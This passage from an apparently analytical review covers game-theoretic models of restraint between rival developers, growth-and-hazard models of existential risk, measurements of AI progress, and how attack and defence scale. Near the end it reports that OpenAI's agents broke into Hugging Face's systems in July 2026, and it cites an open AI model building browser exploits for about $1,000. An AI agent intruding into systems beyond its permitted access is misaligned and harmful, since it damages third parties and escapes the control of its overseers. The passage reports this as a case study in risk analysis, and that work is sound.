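New technology can also make cheating less attractive. If T is 9 but inspectors detect cheating halfway through the year and the other side retaliates at once, the cheat gets 9 for half the year and 1 for the other half, an average of 5, and the threshold falls back to 0.5. Shared fear of disaster can have a similar effect by lowering P. If T is 9 but an unrestrained race is so dangerous that P is −5, the threshold is about 0.43. This works only if each state would still rather race than be the only one to hold back, since otherwise its threat to retaliate would not be credible.

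*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology. Each firm can race, pause or develop at any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

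Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes the danger of racing from that point.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint, because either would do better by racing.
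- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. Both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is still an equilibrium but mutual racing is not. Slowing down for a while would benefit a firm even if its rival never slowed down.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller hazard can sustain restraint. Starting early helps, because a leader already far ahead of safety research will keep racing rather than wait for it to catch up.

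These results support the idea that danger can restrain rivals without a central authority, but only if the danger is large enough. If it is too small to restrain the firms and they race forever, disaster is still certain eventually.

The firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm learns of its rivals' progress only after a delay and the hazard is in the middle range, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. If the hazard is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay is.

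*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats the danger as a transition risk, which comes only from developing the technology further, and assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains from further progress, both will stop. They may both race until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop slowly enough, or if each thinks it too likely that the other is a reckless firm that will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection may not help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

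*Racing to the Precipice* and *Racing to Ruin* model different kinds of information, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. In the first, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, and this information makes the race more dangerous. In the second, firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond. An inspection system that confirmed a halt without revealing how advanced each side was might therefore avoid some of the danger.

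### Payoffs nobody has measured

These models show which conditions favour restraint, but not whether those conditions hold. Even knowing the order of the payoffs is not enough to tell whether an agreement will last. When each state would rather cheat than comply if the other complies (T > R), and would rather both comply than both cheat (R > P), the threshold for cooperation can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

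To measure the payoffs, researchers would have to estimate how much a lead is worth, how quickly a rival would notice cheating, and how likely a race is to end in disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into impatience, disregard for the harm to others, and the desire to win. Each would need its own estimate, because a policy that addressed one might not affect the others.

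The payoffs in a model must also match what leaders believe them to be. If the true hazard is high enough to restrain two firms but both underestimate it, they may race anyway. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. The models also cannot show how much real firms and governments care about that harm.

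Some predictions can be tested without knowing the exact payoffs, such as the prediction that agreements last longer when cheating can be detected quickly. Researchers can compare cases from the history of nuclear weapons and other restricted technologies. But states may sign agreements mainly when they already expect one another to comply, so the members of a treaty that has lasted for decades may have had little temptation to cheat.

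## Models of power, growth and risk over time

The models of rivalry leave out most of what happens to a society as its technology improves over decades. An online post, *The Buckling World Hypothesis*, compares this process to pushing inward on the ends of a plastic ruler. Under gentle pressure, the ruler stays straight and springs back when knocked. Above a certain threshold, it bows up or down and stays bowed.

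### A world that buckles

Technological progress corresponds to the force on the ruler, and state power to its curvature. The post defines state power as a state's capacity to prevent and reduce threats to its security. With moderate technology, state power returns to a middle level after moving too far in either direction. A government drifting towards tyranny cannot watch everyone, so it eventually faces a revolt it did not foresee. Rebels lack the tools to keep the state permanently weak, so order returns after a breakdown.

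Beyond the threshold, neither correction works, so the world moves towards tyranny or anarchy and stays there. Individuals can do enough damage to challenge the state, and a state that responds with advanced surveillance can predict and stop any resistance. States that don't tighten control may collapse, and their people would have to rebuild among dangerous leftover technology or in a ruined climate.

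The post gives no equation, but in a comment its author names the mathematics behind the ruler, a pitchfork bifurcation. The standard equation for one is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=rx-x^3$$

Here x is the departure from the middle level of state power, positive towards tyranny and negative towards anarchy, and r is the level of technology relative to the threshold. At r = −0.25, a small disturbance dies out, halving about every 2.8 units of time. At r = 0.25, it grows until x reaches 0.5 or −0.5. A disturbance of 0.1 then takes about 4 units of time to get halfway to the new state, and one of 0.01 takes about 13. The middle level is therefore resilient only in the first case, though it may persist for a while in both.

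The change in this equation is more gradual and easier to reverse than the post describes. Just past the threshold, at r = 0.01, x settles at only 0.1 or −0.1, and it returns to zero if r falls below zero again. A sudden jump that is hard to reverse needs a different equation, such as dx/dt = rx + x³ − x⁵, where x jumps to about 1 or −1 as soon as r passes zero and does not return until r has fallen below −0.25. How much warning societies would get depends heavily on whether they would change gradually or jump, and we can't tell which from the analogy with a ruler.

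The model illustrates the claim but includes no data to support it. To test the claim, researchers would need a measure of state power across many countries and years, a measure of technology, and records of how quickly countries return to normal after coups, insurgencies and emergencies. Recovery should slow as the threshold approaches. At r = −0.05, for example, a disturbance takes about 14 units of time to halve instead of 2.8. If emergency powers had lasted longer and longer after comparable attacks, that would be some evidence for the model, although governments might also keep them for other reasons.

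A deeper problem is that the model uses a single scale. A state that protects its people with vaccines and air filters has a lot of power by the post's definition, but it isn't necessarily a tyranny. The post acknowledges that the model neglects people's ability to pursue risk-reducing technologies and may be too deterministic.

### Risk from waiting and risk from haste

Moving faster reduces state risk, which builds up while a dangerous condition lasts. But it also gives people less time to prepare, so it may increase transition risk, which comes from the change itself.

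In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applied this to the creation of AI far more capable than any human. He guessed that such a system would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone built it in 2022, and that each year of safety research would lower the chance by about one percentage point. Waiting a year would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. He concluded that delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about one percentage point of other risk a year.

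His threshold is too low while the AI is still very dangerous. Raising the chance of surviving it from 50 to 51 per cent is a relative gain of 2 per cent, which would justify accepting almost 2 per cent of other risk. Suppose that this chance rises by one percentage point a year, that other dangers amount to 1.25 per cent a year, and that a safe AI would end them. The best delay is then about 30 years, which raises the chance of surviving everything from 50 to 55 per cent. If the other dangers amounted to only 0.1 per cent a year, waiting 50 years until the AI was safe would give a 95 per cent chance.

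Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the annual hazard as proportional to the speed of technological development raised to the power ζ. If the world moves through the same series of inventions twice as fast, the annual hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ but lasts half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Annual hazard at double speed | Total risk over the same inventions |
|---|---|---|
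| 0 | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 41% higher | 29% lower |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubled |

When the exponent ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk. When ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed danger no matter when it arrives, as in a "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016. A ζ above 1 would fit a world in which inventions are more dangerous when several arrive together.

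The real world probably has both kinds of risk. Suppose that state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, that transition risk is 0.025 per cent a year at today's speed, and that transition risk rises with the square of speed. Progress that would take a century at today's speed then carries about a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe at half speed, 12 per cent at today's speed, 9.5 per cent at double speed, and 12 per cent again at four times the speed. Stopping altogether would remove the transition risk, but the state risk would continue indefinitely.

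Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate may be finite but is always above zero if there is any state risk. The business publication 2PM quotes this passage in *Strategy* (2026) and takes it to mean that waiting never makes anyone safer and that risk must be "outrun". That does not follow, because the safest rate can be above zero and still be lower than today's. If transition risk in the example were 0.4 per cent a year instead of 0.025 per cent, the safest speed would be half of today's.

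### Two ways out

Partial control over technological change can be unstable and still be more likely to end in safety than in disaster. Suppose that each year it has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a 0.3 per cent chance of ending in lasting safety. It then lasts 1/0.005 = 200 years on average, with only an 8 per cent chance of lasting more than 500 years, and it ends in safety 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of the time.

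If progress doubled both the rate of disaster and the rate at which people find safety, partial control would last half as long. The chance of a safe ending would stay the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Halving the rate of disaster would raise that chance to 75 per cent, and so would doubling the rate at which people find safety. But the average duration of partial control would rise to 250 years in the first case and fall to 125 in the second, so duration is a poor guide to whether a policy is working.

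The buckling world suggests adding lasting tyranny as a third possible outcome. If its chance of arising were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a safe ending would fall to 50 per cent, with a 33 per cent chance of disaster and a 17 per cent chance of tyranny.

Civilization may also recover from a disaster. A more detailed model divides history into stages: preindustrial, industrial, a "time of perils" in which people can wreck their civilization but live on only one planet, and then settlement of several planets and eventually of other stars. A catastrophe may send the survivors back to an earlier stage, from which they may advance again. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of reaching safety, and survivors recover to try again after 80 per cent of disasters, the chance of eventually reaching safety is 88 per cent.

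Later attempts might go worse, because earlier civilizations would have burned the accessible coal and used up much of the phosphorus that farming needs. If the chance of a safe ending fell after each recovery, from 60 per cent to 40, then 20, then zero, the overall chance would be 76 per cent. But survivors might be more careful than their ancestors, which would raise it. Resilience therefore helps in this model, but how much depends on the resources left after each collapse and how careful the survivors are.

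### Why richer societies may buy safety

In the two-exit model, the rates are simply given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain why the hazard might fall. A society with technology level A could consume an amount A, but it can choose to consume only a fraction x of that and give up the rest for safety, through bans on risky production or spending on things like pandemic detection. The annual hazard is

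$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α is above zero, so better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. The exponent β is assumed to be above 1, so each further sacrifice is less effective than the last. It is also assumed to be greater than α, so a society can always lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

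A single planner chooses x over time to maximize people's expected well-being, giving less weight to well-being further in the future. The planner's choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that γ is 2 and that consumption of 1 makes life barely worth living. Well-being is then 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption. People who consume 2 lose 11 per cent of their well-being if they give up a tenth of their consumption, while people who consume 10 lose only about 1 per cent. The richer people also have more to lose in a catastrophe. For both reasons, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury.

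If society starts out poor enough, the planner gives up nothing at first and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough for sacrifices to be worthwhile, x starts to fall. The hazard's path after that depends on γ.

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the total risk is finite and civilization may survive for ever.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and catastrophe is certain eventually.
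- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is again certain.

The rise and fall of the hazard resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first grows with income and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap of ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten years of danger.

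The sacrifices in this simulation are very large. In the long run x, the share of potential consumption that people keep for themselves, falls by 1.2 per cent a year, so it halves about every 58 years. Their consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the relevant sacrifices, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even with those costs included, the planner's society would have to be far more cautious than any that exists.

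Other models differ on whether growth itself is dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares Jones's 2016 model with an early version of Aschenbrenner's. In both, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and societies come to favour safety as they get richer. In Jones's model, growth is merely less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy is more dangerous, but faster growth can help by leading society to turn to safety sooner.

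Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if AI could bring either great wealth or extinction. Jones finds that large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction when γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, but that the acceptable risk is far lower when γ is 2 or more.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption, and that society chooses how long to continue before stopping for good. If society cares only about its final standard of living and the chance of surviving to enjoy it, it should continue for 40 years when γ is 1, at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent, but for only about four and a half years when γ is 2, at a total risk of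 about 4 per cent. A technology that also cured common diseases could justify more risk at any γ, because people would be exchanging one cause of death for another.

A society can also slow down to learn. Suppose that ten economic sectors could adopt a new technology that has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster in every sector that uses it. Letting one sector adopt it first limits the damage to that sector. If ten years pass without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent, and the other sectors can adopt it with more confidence.

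Private firms would tend to adopt too early because each would bear only part of the harm. The trial is also useless against a technology whose first failure would devastate the whole world, the case that matters most to the argument about partial control.

### Without a single planner

These results depend on a planner who can choose for everyone, and no such planner exists under partial control. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, one planner sets x for the whole civilization. Lecture notes from Markus' Academy (2025) describe a social planner making the choice in two of Jones's models as well.

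Extending Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to several countries gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose ten equally rich countries each choose their own x, contribute a tenth of the hazard, and count only their own losses. A country that gives up consumption for safety then receives only a tenth of the benefit. With the parameters of the simulation above, the hazard peaks about 80 years later than under a single planner, at about five times the level. The chance of surviving for ever falls from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. With two countries, it is about 50 per cent.

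Without a planner, wealth still eventually reduces risk, but too late for most of these worlds. The countries in this example ignore the harm they do abroad, though they are not hostile to one another. An agreement that made each country count that harm would restore the planner's result.

Rivalry could further weaken the effect of wealth. A comment on an early draft of the paper, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that fear of conquest can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how high their consumption is. In the formula, a high x gives such a state benefits beyond consumption, so becoming richer does not necessarily make it more careful.

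Concern about catastrophe can make matters worse by strengthening the incentive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build general-purpose AI and finds that this incentive is strongest for the actors who worry most about existential risk and about their rivals' weaker safeguards. A planner who weighed everyone's welfare would have no such incentive. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, people who value the future more always choose more safety.

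Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds more hopefully that if racing makes competitors richer, they eventually stop once they are rich enough, though often later than would be best for everyone. A team with a large lead may be able to take all the precautions a planner would and still win. This supports the idea that wealth can make competitors more cautious even under some competition, but the result assumes that they benefit from racing through consumption rather than security from a rival.

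Rules that work for one developer may also fail when another keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a leading AI developer and a follower during a period of rapid progress. A ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader's own work causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and making the leader do research with older models lowers it to 68 per cent. Both rules fail when the follower races in parallel, because they slow development late in the period, when capability and the monthly risk of catastrophe are already high.

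How much a rule lowers risk also depends on the share of developers it covers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a scenario in which three AI companies together run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A government cap on each company's risk, based on outside assessments, cuts this to 40 per cent. If each company contributed a third of the hazard and the cap covered only two of them, the risk would be about 55 per cent, even if the uncapped company did not speed up in response. These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates.

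Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume good policy. They say that slowing technology could lower total risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the society in their model safer.

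### Whether the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea of a time of perils, after which a civilization is either safe or gone. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) challenges people who rely on this idea while holding that present risk is very high. High risk today is not in itself a reason to expect low risk later.

His later paper, *High risk, low reward*, shows that how long humanity can expect to survive depends heavily on how soon the danger ends. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries on average. If it is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent after that, the average is about 640 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the average is only about 15, because the chance of surviving that period is about 1 per cent.

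Thorstad uses these models to question the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. If the risk is constant, halving it for this century is worth half a century of human life, whether it starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A defender can reply that even a modest chance of lasting safety makes the future very valuable. With a 20 per cent risk per century, a 10 per cent chance that the danger ends after two centuries raises the average future from four centuries to about 68. That is a good reply about value, but the chance of reaching safety would be only about 6 per cent.

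Space settlement is one of several proposed reasons why the danger might end, and Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, defends it against Thorstad. He accepts that dealing with risks one at a time will not be enough and that humanity needs "a real game-changer". If each of five settlements had a 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, and the chances were independent, all five would be destroyed in the same century only about once in 3,000 centuries. But a war between the settlements, or a hostile machine that could travel between them, would make the chances far from independent.

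According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad thinks the argument from wealth is the best argument that the danger is temporary. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less would do little to stop a laboratory from making an engineered pathogen.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model meets this criticism. The hazard now rises directly with technology, and it falls only because society makes sacrifices for safety. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but the result now depends mostly on the assumption that β is greater than α. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology while holding consumption steady halves the hazard. If α is 2.5 instead, the same sacrifice leaves the hazard 41 per cent higher than before, and no society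 could ever make itself safe this way. Whether β exceeds α probably differs between pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI, and no one has measured the exponents for any of them.

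## Measurements and forecasts of speed and damage

There is much more data on the first two premises of the case against partial control, which are that technology raises the damage one act can do and leaves less time for correction.

### Growth and the cost of ideas

World output provides the longest record of the pace of change. In *The World Economy* (2001), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it grew by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1000 and 1820, 2.1 per cent between 1870 and 1913, and 4.9 per cent between 1950 and 1973. Output takes more than 300 years to double at the first rate and about 14 at the last. Growth then fell to around 3 per cent and has stayed near there, so the record shows acceleration over a thousand years but not over the last fifty. Output is also only a rough guide to danger, because the atomic bomb changed the risk of catastrophe but added almost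 nothing to output.

Accelerating trends can end abruptly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this failed projection to warn against assuming that rapid growth will last.

Growth slows partly because discoveries take more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produced by the number of researchers. They found that it halves about every 13 years in the United States. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their circuits at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. In medicine, Thorstad cites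 a fall from over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

Progress has continued because research effort grew about as fast as research productivity fell. Human research effort cannot keep growing like this forever. Without a new source of effort, most obviously AI, change would eventually slow down and societies would have more time to correct their mistakes.

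Thorstad doubts that AI could sustain an acceleration for long. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. A single bottleneck can also limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole is only ten times faster. Physical limits also constrain progress, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains.

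These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. They matter less for the premise about speed, which requires only that technology change faster than institutions can correct for it. If technology advanced at three times its usual pace for twenty years and then slowed, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, but institutions might still have failed to keep up.

### The measured pace of AI

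METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year. Its earlier estimate, from an older set of tasks, was 165 days, which is less than fivefold a year.

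The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that this changed the doubling time by no more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

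A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. Less than three weeks later, in the 11 November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record 174 for its successor, which was above the earlier trend. The index shows that progress has not stalled, but its points have no natural unit, so nobody can convert the eight-point gain into an amount of danger.

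The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives further reasons for caution: Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful, the scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding came after Anthropic's chief executive had publicly asked the industry to slow down.

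AI does worse where success is a matter of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

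OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, forecasts based on those trends overestimate the speed of progress. Even so, OpenAI's estimated completion rate doubled in seven months, and most legislation takes longer than that.

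All these figures describe software and research on AI itself. They are weak evidence about the speed of biology or weapons engineering.

### Ordinary losses and extreme ones

Damage has to be measured by both the average loss and the worst possible loss. The average has mostly improved. The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2021 that weather, climate and water disasters killed about 170 people a day in the 1970s and 1980s and about 40 a day in the 2010s, although reported disasters became more common and economic losses rose sevenfold. In the United States, accidental deaths at work fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 4 in 1997, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding worldwide fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million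 between 2018 and 2022.

This is evidence that societies can learn to control dangerous technology. But they learned largely by investigating crashes and explosions, which is possible only if each failure leaves most people alive.

No recorded accident has come near Bostrom's threshold for devastation either, which is 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. The collapse of the Banqiao dam and others in China in 1975, one of the deadliest engineering failures, killed at least 26,000 people and, by some estimates, well over 100,000.

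Average losses can fall while the small chance of an enormous loss grows. Suppose better safety cuts accidental deaths from 100,000 a year to 40,000, while a new technology creates a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that kills a billion people. The expected loss has risen to about a million deaths a year, but there is a 95 per cent chance that fifty years will pass without such an accident, and anyone who looked only at the death toll over those years would conclude that the world had become safer.

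Even the true average can mislead, because it can fall while civilization faces a new danger. If the chance of the great accident were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be about 50,000 deaths a year, half what it was at the start.

### Whether large wars are becoming rarer

The dispute about war has the same problem. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run. Great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and deaths in battle have fallen as a share of world population since 1945. He credits trade, democracy, international organizations and changing attitudes, among other causes. If he is right, some of the restraints that partial control relies on have been getting stronger.

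Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) replied that the deaths are too unevenly distributed for an average to be very informative. A few wars account for most of the dead, so a period without one of them looks peaceful even if the risk of war has not changed. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, they studied wars over 2,000 years and found no trend in the time between the largest ones. They also concluded that the average in the historical record is far below the true average, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

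In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that the rate at which states start conflicts fell after the Cold War, but that there was no long decline before then. He also found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow very large. The finding about size is more important for the premise about damage, which concerns how bad a single war could be.

The long peace does not establish that the worst wars have become less likely. By a rough calculation, if wars on the scale of the world wars came at random, once a century on average, there would be a 44 per cent chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945. Aaron Clauset (2018), who analysed wars between states since 1823, estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. The data also do not refute Pinker, whose case rests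 partly on causes that a count of wars cannot test.

### What small groups can afford

Robin Hanson complained in 2018 that he had seen no data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage. There are now some data on cost. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, a freely downloadable AI model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable models perform about as well on cybersecurity as the best restricted models did six or seven months earlier, so a company that restricts a dangerous capability may keep it from the public for only about half a year. The price of any given level of AI performance is also falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to a report summarized by Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 8 October 2026).

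The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen, from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

These figures are prices and don't measure damage, which is what Hanson asked about. An attack on a browser is far less harmful than one that devastates civilization, and the cost of the equipment, skill and secrecy needed for a worse attack may not have fallen much. Still, the figures make it harder to assume that the number of capable actors will stay small.

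### How attack and defence scale

Cheaper tools help defenders as well as attackers, so their effect on damage depends on which side gains more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that, for invasions and some cyberattacks, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of cyberattacks starts with N flaws in a piece of software. An attacker who makes an effort A finds A of them at random, and a defender who makes an effort D finds and repairs D of them, up to the limit of N. The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not is

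$$\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

In their model of an invasion, the defender must spread an army along a border while the attacker picks where to strike. Suppose the border has ten points, each point has room for one unit of troops from each side, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. The table shows how well the attacker does when the two sides invest equally.

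| Investment by each side | Unrepaired flaws the attacker holds (N = 10) | Units that break through the border |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest little, the defender leaves many gaps, and a stronger attacker can exploit more of them. But the number of gaps is finite, so once the defender has covered nearly all of them, more effort by the attacker achieves nothing.

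This result is encouraging for people who hope that protection will end the danger, but the world may first have to pass through the worst conditions in the table. AI that finds software flaws would raise both sides' investment at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe think its short-term effect is ambiguous. In the long run, it would strongly favour defence if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Defenders would also need near-complete coverage, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

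*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defenders' later advantage does not help companies that don't invest in defense. In the model, if attackers raise their effort to 10 while a hospital stays at 1, the attackers hold nine out of ten flaws.

Some contests may never reach the stage that favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably one of them. If a tenth of missiles get through no matter how many missiles and interceptors the two sides build, one gets through in an attack with ten missiles and ten get through in an attack with a hundred. Biology may be another. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a weaker model had designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers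 currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful at all to ask which side has the advantage, because "advantage" can mean how easy an attack is, how much harm it does or how tempting it is to launch. The harm matters most for the survival of civilization, since attackers could win most small contests for centuries without causing devastation.

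### The pacing problem

Governments have difficulty keeping up with new technology, which writers on technology policy call the "pacing problem". *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives several causes. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, companies can pay more than governments and so hire the best people, and interest groups lobby to keep rules that benefit them. Governments also face the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new and nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

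These are plausible causes of delay, but Clarke and Whittlestone do not measure it. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) recounts this history. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would double about nine times during a process of that length.

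The agency chose asbestos because governments had responded badly to it, so the case is weak evidence of the usual delay. Regulators and aircraft manufacturers made flying far safer while traffic grew enormously. To test the premise properly, researchers would need a representative sample of technologies, with the dates when each one's danger became apparent and effective controls began, and the harm done in between. A long delay may be tolerable if the harm is small or reversible.

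People can also tighten control quickly after a shock. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after July, when the company's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But this faster growth followed a failure that people could recover from.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

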